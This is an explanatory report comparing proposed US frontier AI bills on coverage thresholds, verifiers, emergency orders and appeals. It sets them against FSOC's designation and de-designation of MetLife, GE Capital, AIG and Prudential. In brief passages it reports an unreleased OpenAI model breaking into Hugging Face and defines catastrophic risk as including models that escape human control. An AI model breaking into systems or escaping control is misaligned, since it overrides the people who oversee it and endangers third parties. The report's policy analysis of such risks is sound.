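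| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | July version in House committee, since revised | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What must be shown | To stop a model, the government must find an imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | The model must earn approval | The model must meet government safety standards |
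| Does release wait? | No | Yes, for approval | Yes, for testing, after which Commerce can block it |

### Which models the bills cover

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the largest Llama 3.1 model counts as a systemic-risk model in the EU but would not be a frontier model under the bill.

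The bill then adds financial tests. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Only very large developers must hire an independent verification organisation, but the government can issue an emergency order against anyone who develops a frontier model.

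The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review these thresholds at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. Raising a threshold would help developers of ordinary models that it had come to cover as computing became cheaper. It would not extend coverage to a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to fall below the threshold, even though the bill requires the Under Secretary to take such efficiency gains into account. The NSA's test has no compute threshold, so the NSA could designate a small but skilled hacking model that the FRONTIER Act would not cover.

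California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use a threshold of 10^26 operations, and put their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Because the thresholds are in the statutes, changing them normally takes a vote of the state legislature. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists both laws among the Act's targets. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues.

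### Who decides, and on what evidence

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they divide the work differently. Under the July FRONTIER Act, verification organisations licensed by the Under Secretary would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model.

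The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the bill for establishing this important office in a single line of its definitions.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must help with certain weapons, carry out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. A risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending", which gives the Secretary broad discretion.

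The bill includes a limited test of marginal risk. It excludes danger from information that people can already get in much the same form from sources other than general-purpose AI models. That restriction would have weakened Anthropic's main defence in June, that other models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic might have had another argument, because for weapons the bill counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", and anyone could use GPT-5.5. But disregarding other models avoids the weakness that Anthropic's jailbreak scale has when several equally dangerous models are on sale.

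The SAFE AI Act would rely less on private verifiers. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. Testing before internal use matters because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. CAISI could also make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

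### Whether release waits

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer would publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks by the time it released the model. It would not need permission to release the model. This avoids delaying harmless models, but the government might learn of a serious danger only when the public already had access.

MONITOR would require approval before a model's release. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. It would catch more of the dangerous models in time, but it would also delay every harmless one during the review. A licensing law could also face a First Amendment challenge. If courts treat a model's software or answers as protected speech, the government would probably have to set clear standards, decide promptly, allow court review and justify any refusal.

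SAFE falls between the two. It would provide for testing before release and let the Secretary of Commerce block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI and Anthropic could each release several generations of models in that time.

### Appeals and exits

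Under the emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Secretary can serve a provisional order on a developer based on a preliminary judgement that its model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent to wait and the Secretary puts the reasons in writing.

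The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the developer sees the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports it. The provisional order ends by 15 April. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding before then. A final order lasts up to 90 days, so it could run until mid-July. Renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

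The developer can also ask the Secretary to lift an order early and must get an answer within 14 days. Every order states the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk has passed. If the Secretary refuses, a second request is guaranteed a full review only if it includes substantially new facts. This gives developers a much clearer way to get an order lifted than Anthropic had in June.

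The weak point is the developer's limited access to an independent judge. The Secretary decides the hearing or picks the officer who conducts it. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds, so an order that the Secretary lets lapse might never get ordinary court review. The June export order lasted 18 days, well within the 45 days allowed for a provisional order. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, but the restrictions stay in force unless the court suspends them. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

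The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other order issued on that ground. Officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason. Commerce's letter to Anthropic, for example, cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. A court would have to decide whether fear of catastrophe was the real reason for such an order.

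An emergency order also covers any model later trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs or weights, unless the Secretary decides otherwise. This deals with distillation more directly than the EU's compute total does. But it could cover a weak student model that learned only harmless skills, and that model's developer would then need the Secretary to narrow the order.

The other two proposals are less clear about challenges. The announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "due process" under SAFE without describing a hearing or setting deadlines. Deadlines matter even more under a licensing law like MONITOR, because a developer refused approval stays off the market while it appeals.

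Ending an emergency order would not remove a model from the FRONTIER Act's basic category. Its training compute would still be above 10^26 operations, and the July text gives a developer no way to show that its model is harmless or out of date. The model would leave the category only if the Under Secretary raised the threshold for everyone. Developers could leave the "large" and "very large" groups more easily, because their revenue and spending are recalculated every month under the bill.

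## MetLife's challenge to its financial-stability designation

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has designated four nonbank financial companies, and only MetLife, the largest US life insurer, sued. FSOC designated MetLife in December 2014 because it decided that the company's failure could endanger the wider economy. A federal judge cancelled the designation in March 2016. The government appealed but later dropped the case, so no higher court has ruled on how much evidence such a designation needs.

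### Why Congress created the power

In September 2008 the US government rescued AIG, an insurance group that was close to collapse and had ties to many large banks. *Brief for Appellant* (Mizer, Phillips and colleagues, 2016), the government's appeal brief in the MetLife case, cites a Senate report that found federal regulators had no meaningful oversight of companies like AIG. The report also found that none of these regulators was responsible for working out how a single company's failure would affect the financial system.

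Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. The act used a proxy threshold for companies that own banks, putting any with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter Federal Reserve rules. It set no figure for nonbanks and instead created FSOC, made up mostly of the heads of federal financial agencies, to judge them one at a time.

MetLife's history shows why Congress didn't want to rely on bank ownership alone. The Federal Reserve supervised MetLife from 2001 until early 2013 because the company owned a bank. MetLife then gave up the bank and left federal supervision, although it still had about $900 billion in assets. In July 2013, FSOC told the company it was under review.

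Once FSOC designates a company, the Federal Reserve supervises the whole group and sets rules on its capital, borrowing, risk management and liquidity (its ability to pay what it owes at short notice), as Kress (2019) testified to the Senate. The company must also plan for its own orderly failure and notify the Federal Reserve before it buys shares in certain large financial companies. When FSOC designated MetLife, the Federal Reserve had not yet written these rules for insurers, so nobody could say what they would cost.

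### Two standards and ten considerations

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC designate a nonbank under two standards. The distress standard applies when "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The activities standard applies when the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could threaten that stability, even if the company is healthy. FSOC used only the distress standard for MetLife, which caused problems for FSOC in court.

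Whichever standard it uses, FSOC must consider:

1. the company's leverage, meaning how much it relies on borrowing;
2. its off-balance-sheet exposures;
3. its dealings with other significant financial companies;
4. its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and state and local governments, and of liquidity for the financial system;
5. its importance as a source of credit for low-income, minority or underserved communities;
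6. how far it manages assets for others instead of owning them, and how widely the ownership is spread;
7. the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness and mix of its activities;
8. how far other agencies already regulate it;
9. the amount and nature of its financial assets;
10. the amount and types of its liabilities, including its reliance on short-term funding.

A catch-all adds "any other risk-related factors" that FSOC deems appropriate. Like the EU's criteria for AI models, the list is a factor test. It does not mention how likely a company is to fail or the cost of designating it, and much of the lawsuit was about whether FSOC had to consider these anyway.

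FSOC's 2012 guidance sorted the considerations into six categories. FSOC would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability (whether other firms could replace the company's services) to judge how much damage the company's distress might do. It would use leverage, liquidity risk and existing regulation to "assess the vulnerability" of the company to distress.

### From screening to decision

FSOC began with a numerical screen. A company went forward if it had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as a set amount of debt. FSOC then studied the remaining companies using public information and data from other regulators. MetLife did not know about either stage at the time, according to *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), the ruling that cancelled the designation.

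MetLife learned of the review on 16 July 2013, when the review reached its third and most detailed stage. Over the next 14 months, MetLife's representatives met FSOC's staff 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. On 4 September 2014, FSOC voted to propose designating MetLife and sent the company 270 pages of reasons. MetLife asked for a hearing and put its case to the full council on 3 November.

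Two-thirds of FSOC's voting members, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs it, must approve a designation. With ten members voting, that meant at least seven. On 18 December they voted nine to one to designate MetLife, and FSOC gave the company a 341-page explanation. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2014) also published a much shorter version without MetLife's confidential data.

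This was far more process than Anthropic got before the export order of June 2026, but it still had weaknesses. In a statement for a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2015, the life insurers' trade association complained that companies could not see the whole record FSOC used to propose a designation. It also objected that the same staff gathered the facts, made the case for designation and helped judge it.

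### How distress at MetLife could spread

For its analysis, FSOC assumed that MetLife was in imminent danger of insolvency or default while the economy was weak and other financial firms were under stress. It then asked how the damage could spread. It did not find that the company was likely to fail.

One route was exposure, the losses of MetLife's creditors. MetLife had about $16 billion in long-term debt and $52 billion in funding agreements (contracts that work much like loans from investors) and similar obligations. It also owed about $30 billion under a securities lending programme, in which it lent out bonds, took cash as security and invested the cash. Money market funds, which many savers consider as safe as bank accounts, held over half of one kind of MetLife's short-term notes. FSOC calculated that if MetLife defaulted, the share price of up to 65 funds could fall below the usual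 $1. In 2008, such a fall at one fund had started a run on others.

The other main route was a forced sale of assets. Investors might refuse to renew about $35 billion in notes, and firms that had borrowed MetLife's bonds might return them and ask for their cash. Policyholders could withdraw about $49 billion with little or no penalty. To pay them all, MetLife might have to sell bonds quickly. Its US corporate bonds equalled more than four days of average trading in the whole market, and its asset-backed securities more than 12 days. These sales could lower prices and hurt other insurers that held similar assets.

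MetLife could delay many of these payments for up to six months. FSOC replied that a delay might frighten customers of other insurers into withdrawing their money too. That could happen, but the reply made FSOC's theory hard to disprove, because FSOC treated both fast and slow payment as dangerous.

FSOC also considered whether MetLife's collapse would deprive the economy of a critical service. MetLife had about 15 percent of the life and health insurance market, but FSOC thought competitors could take over most of the business, and it did not base the designation on this risk.

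State regulators already supervised MetLife's insurance subsidiaries, but FSOC argued that these regulators had little power over the parent company and had never dealt with distress at an insurer of MetLife's size. State guarantee schemes, which protect policyholders when an insurer fails, could raise only $2.9 billion a year for life insurance and $3.4 billion for annuities nationwide.

Roy Woodall, who held the FSOC seat reserved for someone with insurance expertise, cast the only vote against designation. He shared some of the concerns about MetLife's activities but disagreed with parts of the analysis, including FSOC's view of what state regulators could do. He suggested that FSOC should have considered the activities standard instead. MetLife told the court that he had also criticised FSOC for not regulating the risky activities themselves. Adam Hamm, who represented state insurance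 commissioners and had no vote, objected that FSOC had undervalued state regulation.

Hamm's objection is less surprising because he was defending the system he worked in. Woodall's is harder to dismiss. *Testimony of S. Roy Woodall, Jr* (Woodall, 2015) points out that every other voting member except the Treasury secretary was a federal financial regulator, and that no federal agency regulates insurers the way the states do. However, the head of the Federal Insurance Office, who like Hamm was a nonvoting member, raised no concerns.

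### What the court could review

MetLife sued in January 2015. Under Dodd-Frank, a court can cancel a designation only if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The judge asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally, not whether the judge would have decided the same way.

The case went to Rosemary Collyer, a federal district judge in Washington. She first issued a two-page order, and the court unsealed her full opinion on 7 April 2016, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016).

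Collyer rejected one of MetLife's arguments, that it was ineligible for designation. A company is eligible only if at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets comes from or relates to financial activities, and MetLife claimed that its large foreign insurance business did not count. FSOC had pointed out that in 2000, when MetLife wanted the legal status of a financial holding company, it told the Federal Reserve that the vast majority of its subsidiaries were financial.

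### Vulnerability and the likelihood of failure

FSOC lost on three other points. First, in its 2012 guidance, FSOC had reserved three of its six categories for assessing a company's vulnerability to distress, but in the MetLife decision it said that all six served only to assess the effects of distress. Collyer ruled that an agency may change its policy, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. FSOC had given no reasons because it insisted that its policy had not changed.

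FSOC answered that the same weaknesses make a company vulnerable and determine how far its problems spread. For example, a company that relies on short-term loans is more likely to run out of cash, and has to sell assets faster when it does. Mizer and colleagues added that FSOC had examined MetLife's leverage, liquidity and regulation in detail, and that its guidance only described how it would apply the law.

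This reply is partly persuasive. FSOC could assess MetLife's weak points without estimating the chance that it would fail. Collyer thought FSOC had promised to assess likelihood because it had written that companies with certain weaknesses were "more likely to be more vulnerable", but that phrase is weak evidence of such a promise. She was right, though, that the decision did not match the guidance, and MetLife had prepared its submissions with the guidance in mind.

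The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group that supported FSOC, argued that Congress had asked what would happen if MetLife got into distress, not how likely that was. The wording of the distress standard supports this view, since it requires only that distress "could" pose a threat.

Macey (2015), a law professor who supported MetLife in court, told Congress that FSOC had broken a basic principle of risk regulation by refusing to consider whether its scenarios were even remotely likely.

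Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and federal supervision would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $200 million a year. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100 each year, the expected loss is $5 billion a year and supervision saves $2.5 billion of it, far more than it costs. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $50 million and supervision saves only $25 million, an eighth of its cost. A regulator that looks only at the $500 billion would treat both cases alike.

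Nobody can reliably tell whether a large company that has never failed has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. AIG's collapse surprised most people. If FSOC had to prove a specific probability, it might not be able to designate a company until the company was visibly in trouble, which is too late to start building up capital. The most sensible requirement seems to be that FSOC give a rough range, with reasons, and explain whether its decision would change at the low end.

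Collyer required even that only because FSOC's own guidance did, so her ruling did not extend the requirement to regulators in general. She accepted that FSOC had authority to interpret the law. If this had been her only objection, FSOC could have rewritten the guidance, explained why and tried again.

### Estimating the losses

Collyer also found that FSOC had assumed the damage it needed to show. In its guidance, FSOC had defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of financial markets "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". When it designated MetLife, FSOC added up what the company owed and repeatedly wrote that creditors "could" suffer losses. It did not estimate the losses, identify which institutions would have to cut back or explain how markets would then become unstable.

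The disagreement was sharpest over collateral, the assets a creditor can keep if it isn't repaid. MetLife wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion from its exposure figures to account for collateral. FSOC refused, arguing that creditors would sell the collateral, which would push down prices and move the harm from the exposure channel to the asset-sale channel. Collyer replied that FSOC had not measured the harm in either channel.

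The securities lending programme shows how much the choice of figure matters. MetLife generally took $102 in cash for every $100 of bonds it lent. If it owed borrowers $30 billion in cash, they held about $29.4 billion of its bonds:

$30 billion ÷ 1.02 ≈ $29.4 billion

If MetLife defaulted, the borrowers could keep the bonds, so they would initially lose about $0.6 billion. If they all sold the bonds at once and prices fell by 10 percent, they would lose about $3.5 billion. FSOC was therefore right that collateral doesn't remove the danger, but the $30 billion figure greatly overstated the direct loss.

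FSOC defended the gross figures as a measure of how closely MetLife was connected to other firms, and said exposures remained substantial after accounting for collateral. Mizer and colleagues argued that the 2008 crisis had shown how unpredictable the effects of a failure are, and that Collyer was asking for an impossible forecast of the next crisis.

Nobody could have made an exact forecast, but FSOC could have tested several scenarios with different price falls and shown which would cause serious damage. It had begun this analysis for asset sales by comparing MetLife's holdings with daily trading in each market. Collyer's criticism is therefore more convincing about exposure, where FSOC mostly listed debts, than about asset sales.

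She also noted that evidence of interconnectedness would fit the activities standard better. Under the distress standard, FSOC had to connect MetLife's distress to severe damage in the economy. FSOC might have avoided part of that difficulty if it had considered the activities standard, as Woodall suggested.

### The duty to weigh costs

FSOC had chosen not to consider what designation would cost MetLife because it thought the law did not require it to. Collyer ruled that this was unreasonable, relying on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Michigan v. EPA*. In that case, the Environmental Protection Agency had to decide whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary", and it refused to consider the cost, which it estimated at $9.6 billion a year. The Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does "significantly more harm than good".

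The catch-all in section 113 also contains the word "appropriate", but it covers only "risk-related" factors. To show that cost was one of these, Collyer used MetLife's argument, which FSOC had not answered, that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken the company and make distress more likely.

FSOC pointed out that Congress had expressly required cost-benefit analysis in other parts of Dodd-Frank, but not for designations. It also said the relevant costs would come from Federal Reserve rules that did not yet exist. Collyer answered that FSOC had called cost irrelevant when it made the decision, so it could not defend the decision later by saying it was too early to measure the costs. FSOC might have had a better case if it had said from the start that the costs were too uncertain to estimate.

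Mizer and colleagues wrote that treating cost as a risk-related factor had no basis "in the statute or common sense". They also stressed that Congress had let FSOC decide which additional factors to consider.

This is the most disputable part of the ruling. Collyer relied on FSOC's guidance to show that "risk" includes the company's own risk of distress. If FSOC had rewritten the guidance to cover only effects on the economy, her argument would have lost much of its support. Her argument also applies only to costs that make distress more likely, which would not obviously include higher prices for MetLife's customers.

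As policy, though, ignoring costs altogether is hard to defend. At the hearing, MetLife's chief executive told FSOC in confidence that the company had hired a firm to study breaking it up if it was designated. A break-up would have been expensive, but it might have reduced the risk that worried FSOC. A decision-maker could hardly know whether designation was worthwhile without considering a possible break-up.

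Commentators disagreed about how much analysis Collyer required. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew, who chaired FSOC, said she required a formal cost-benefit analysis. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor writing in The Washington Times (2016), thought FSOC had to consider only whether designation would create risks for MetLife or the markets. Scott's reading fits the term "risk-related" better, but Collyer also complained that nobody could tell whether the designation did more harm than good, which suggests she wanted a broader comparison.

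### An appeal without a ruling

The government appealed on 8 April 2016, and the D.C. Circuit heard arguments on 24 October. Donald Trump won the presidential election two weeks later. In April 2017, with the case still undecided, he ordered a review of how FSOC designates companies, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2017) reported back that November.

In January 2018, FSOC and MetLife filed a *Joint Stipulated Motion to Voluntarily Dismiss Appeal* (2018), asking the D.C. Circuit to dismiss the appeal "with prejudice", which meant that the government could not revive it. The court did so on 23 January in a brief order, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018), without discussing who was right.

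MetLife stayed free of the designation, but the legal questions remained open because a district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court. A designated company can sue in Washington or where it is headquartered, and another judge could agree with Collyer that FSOC must consider costs, or side with the government.

The ruling still affected companies that FSOC had not designated. Money and Banking's *FSOC and Systemic Risk* (2017), a commentary by economists, argued that the ruling had made FSOC's power to designate companies less of a deterrent. A company that expects to defeat a designation in court has less reason to reduce its risks to avoid one.

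FSOC adopted tests of likelihood and cost in 2019, dropped the likelihood test in 2023, and proposed in March 2026 to require both again (Federal Register, 2026). By then it had no designated nonbanks left, because it had released GE Capital, AIG and Prudential between 2016 and 2018 (Dinwoodie, 2024).

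## How GE Capital, AIG and Prudential were de-designated

MetLife had its designation overturned in court. FSOC lifted the designations of the other three companies, GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, and published its reasons each time. GE Capital had shed more than half of its assets by the time its designation was lifted. AIG had shrunk by about a tenth since its designation, and Prudential had grown.

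### The yearly review

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires FSOC to review each designation at least once a year. FSOC must rescind a designation if it finds that the company no longer meets the distress standard or the activities standard. Two-thirds of the voting members serving at the time, including the Treasury secretary, must agree.

Designating a company and removing its designation take the same supermajority, so a divided council tends to leave its status unchanged. If six of ten members think a designated company has become harmless, it stays designated, even though the other four could not have designated it by themselves. The Treasury secretary can also block a removal alone.

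FSOC starts a review by writing to the company, which can then meet FSOC's staff and submit evidence. The review focuses on what has changed at the company or in its markets. This means FSOC doesn't have to repeat its original analysis every year, but it is unclear what should happen if the company hasn't changed and the original analysis was wrong. Roy Woodall, FSOC's insurance expert, thought the focus on changes might not fit the law, under which the test is whether a company could pose a threat now.

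Some reviews took longer than a year. AIG's last one took 18 months and Prudential's took almost 29, partly because AIG asked for more time and Prudential asked FSOC to wait for the MetLife appeal.

### GE Capital sold most of its business

GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric (GE). When FSOC designated it in July 2013, GE Capital was the largest US issuer of commercial paper. These are short-term notes that a company sells to investors and usually replaces with new ones when they fall due. If investors had stopped buying them, GE Capital might have had to sell assets quickly or cut its lending. Money market funds held much of the paper, so trouble at GE Capital could have started a run on those funds.

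In April 2015 GE announced it would sell most of its finance business. The figures below come from FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016).

| GE Capital | End of 2012 | End of 2015, adjusted for sales in early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Commercial paper (part of short-term funding) | $43 billion | $5 billion |
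| Cash and other highly liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion |

In 2012 GE Capital's liquid assets equaled only 58 percent of its short-term funding. After the sales they were five and a half times its short-term funding, so the company could have repaid all its short-term lenders without selling anything hard to sell. It had also given up its US banks and stopped lending to US consumers and small businesses, and money market funds no longer held its debt.

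FSOC de-designated GE Capital even though some risk remained. The company was still complex, and it could draw on a $42 billion credit line from GE, which had its own credit lines with 44 financial institutions. Trouble at GE Capital could still have spread to those institutions, though on a smaller scale than before.

FSOC's staff had been discussing the planned changes with GE Capital since early 2015. On 31 March 2016 the company formally asked FSOC to rescind its designation, and FSOC agreed unanimously on 28 June. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said the decision showed that designation was "a two-way process", according to *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016), by Better Markets, a supporter of Dodd-Frank, called the decision proof that the law was working as designed.

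The designation's role in causing the sales is less certain. GE gave business reasons: conditions had changed for finance companies that relied on borrowing from large investors, other owners would value some of the assets more, and it was a good time to sell. The Federal Reserve didn't issue its special rules for GE Capital until July 2015, three months after GE announced its plan to sell. But GE knew the rules were coming, so they may have influenced its decision.

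After FSOC removed the designation, no US regulator supervised GE Capital as a whole. If the company had returned to short-term borrowing, FSOC would have had to start a new designation.

### AIG divided the council

AIG, like GE Capital, had $549 billion in assets at the end of 2012. Four years later it still had $498 billion, 9 percent less, according to FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis*. AIG had more than $1 trillion in 2007, before the financial crisis, but about 90 percent of the reduction since then came before FSOC designated it.

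AIG's debt fell faster, from $73 billion to $31 billion. More than half of that drop came from selling an aircraft-leasing business along with its debts. AIG also sold its mortgage insurer and cut back its trading in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets). Other financial firms therefore stood to lose less if AIG failed.

These changes did little to address FSOC's other main concern. Many of AIG's customers could withdraw cash from their life insurance policies and annuities (savings contracts that can pay a regular income), and AIG might have to sell bonds quickly to pay them. In 2013 FSOC had warned that frightened customers might withdraw despite penalties and extra tax. By 2017 it had studied how customers behaved in past crises and concluded that fewer would do so. FSOC still called the risk "material" but expected smaller forced sales. It kept the amounts that customers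 could withdraw confidential, so outsiders could not check the estimate.

The council voted six to three on 22 September 2017 to release AIG. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin, Federal Reserve Chair Janet Yellen, Woodall and three other members voted for the release. Martin Gruenberg, Richard Cordray and Melvin Watt, who headed the federal agencies for deposit insurance, consumer finance and housing finance, voted against it. The tenth member, Jay Clayton of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had recused himself.

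The six votes to release AIG were two-thirds of nine members but not of ten. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2017) for that day show that Mnuchin, on the advice of Treasury lawyers, did not count Clayton, who was recused, as a member "then serving". Mnuchin argued that counting recused members would give a recusal the same effect as a "no" vote, and that interested parties could then try to force recusals to block a decision. Watt replied that the law gives the council ten voting members, so AIG's release needed seven votes.

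Mnuchin's reading of the law was reasonable, but Gruenberg had asked the council to settle the question before it voted on AIG. The members instead decided it a week after that vote, when they all knew which answer would release the company. They backed Mnuchin six to three, with the same members opposed, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2017) for 29 September. This simple majority was enough to adopt his reading of the two-thirds rule and release AIG.

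The council avoided the problem with Prudential a year later. Clayton recused himself again, but another SEC commissioner, Elad Roisman, voted in his place, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018) reported. ("SIFI", for systemically important financial institution, is the common name for a designated company.)

Gruenberg made the most detailed case against releasing AIG. In FSOC's *Views of Financial Stability Oversight Council Members*, he wrote that customers could still withdraw their money as easily as in 2013 and that AIG's life insurance and annuity business had grown. FSOC had kept the designation in 2014 and 2015 but had now changed its assumptions. It relied on the failures of much smaller insurers in milder conditions, which he thought gave little evidence of what would happen if AIG failed in a severe crisis.

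Cordray thought nothing in the new analysis justified a different answer. He said GE Capital had shrunk deliberately, whereas AIG had shrunk because its business model "blew up". The reason for shrinking matters less than he suggested, since a smaller company can do less damage whatever made it shrink. Watt accepted FSOC's conclusion about distress but objected that the council had never separately examined whether AIG's activities could pose a threat even if the company was healthy.

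The members who voted for release had different reasons. Yellen (2017), in *Statement of Chair Janet L. Yellen*, still thought that regulators had "acted sensibly" when they designated AIG. Mark McWatters, who headed the credit union regulator, thought FSOC would not designate AIG if it came before the council as an unknown "Company X". Keith Noreika, the acting head of a bank regulator, opposed designating individual companies at all and was glad that FSOC was "getting out of that line of business".

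### Prudential had grown

FSOC designated Prudential, an insurance group, in September 2013 by seven votes to two. Between the end of 2012 and 2017, the company's assets rose from $709 billion to $832 billion, according to FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018). Some of the growth was in accounts whose customers bear the investment losses. Without those accounts, Prudential's assets still grew by about 15 percent, from $456 billion to $525 billion.

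In some ways Prudential had become safer. Its debt fell from $29 billion to $20 billion, and it held more capital for its size. But FSOC acknowledged that parts of Prudential's business had "not changed materially" and that other firms' overall exposure to it through the capital markets was about the same. FSOC also warned that Prudential tended to do badly when share prices fell, so it might get into trouble when markets were already weak.

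FSOC removed the designation mainly because it no longer expected Prudential's forced asset sales to be so damaging. It relied on three estimates of how many customers would withdraw their money. Kress, in *The Last SIFI*, found serious problems with each:

- **AIG's customers in the 2008 crisis.** The government supported AIG with an $85 billion rescue that September, which gave customers a reason to stay.
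- **Insurers that failed in the early 1990s.** These companies were small, and they failed while the wider markets were stable.
- **A model from A.M. Best, a credit rating agency.** A.M. Best's analysts did not cite the data or past cases behind its assumptions.

FSOC admitted the weaknesses of the two historical comparisons but used them anyway. That is somewhat defensible, because no insurer as large as Prudential had failed without a rescue, so there was no good precedent. FSOC also tested withdrawals that were severe by historical standards. But the comparisons were still weak evidence that few customers would leave, and Kress thinks FSOC should have built its own models.

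Kress's sharpest criticism is that FSOC was inconsistent in its use of SRISK, a measure that estimates how short of capital a company would be after a steep market fall. When FSOC de-designated AIG, it cited the company's low SRISK as a good sign. A year later, Prudential had the third-highest SRISK of any US financial company, and FSOC replied that the measure did not suit insurers. That may be correct, but the same objection applied to AIG, which is also an insurer.

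Kress also argues that the decision was illegal, because FSOC had committed to focus on changes since its last review but instead reconsidered its 2013 judgement. A judge had overturned MetLife's designation partly because FSOC departed from its own guidance. But "focus" does not require FSOC to ignore everything else, and it would be strange to keep a company designated because of an earlier mistake. Kress's claim that FSOC ignored how much other regulators supervised Prudential looks overstated, since the decision describes new powers of New Jersey's insurance regulator.

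The vote on 16 October 2018 was unanimous. Kress attributes the outcome largely to President Trump's appointees and suggests that Prudential had waited for a friendlier council. Politics probably affected the timing, since Prudential asked FSOC to resume the review in November 2017, the month the Treasury recommended a tougher test for designations. But politics doesn't explain Watt's vote. He had opposed AIG's release, but in *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency*, Watt (2018) agreed that Prudential no longer met the distress standard. He repeated his complaint that nobody had examined the activities standard, though he believed Prudential would not meet that standard either.

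### Three reasons to remove a designation

A company can leave the category because the risk fell, because the evidence improved or because the decision-makers changed their standard. Suppose FSOC designates an insurer whose customers could withdraw $100 billion. FSOC expects half of the money to leave in a crisis, which would force the insurer to sell $50 billion of bonds, and it considers anything above $40 billion dangerous. The designation could end in any of these ways:

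- **The risk falls.** The insurer reduces the withdrawable amount to $60 billion, so the expected sales drop to $30 billion.
- **The evidence improves.** Research shows that only a quarter of the money would leave, so the expected sales drop to $25 billion.
- **The standard changes.** New council members decide that only sales above $60 billion are dangerous. The insurer and the $50 billion estimate stay the same.

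FSOC de-designated GE Capital because the risk it posed had fallen. At AIG, the risk from debt and derivatives had fallen, and new evidence also lowered the estimate of forced sales. FSOC said its Prudential decision rested mostly on better evidence.

The standard also seems to have changed. The legal test is whether a company's distress "could pose a threat". According to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018), Mnuchin released Prudential because there was "not a significant risk that the company could pose a threat". That adds a test of probability. A company whose failure could do great damage, but probably wouldn't, might stay designated under the law's wording but be released under Mnuchin's.

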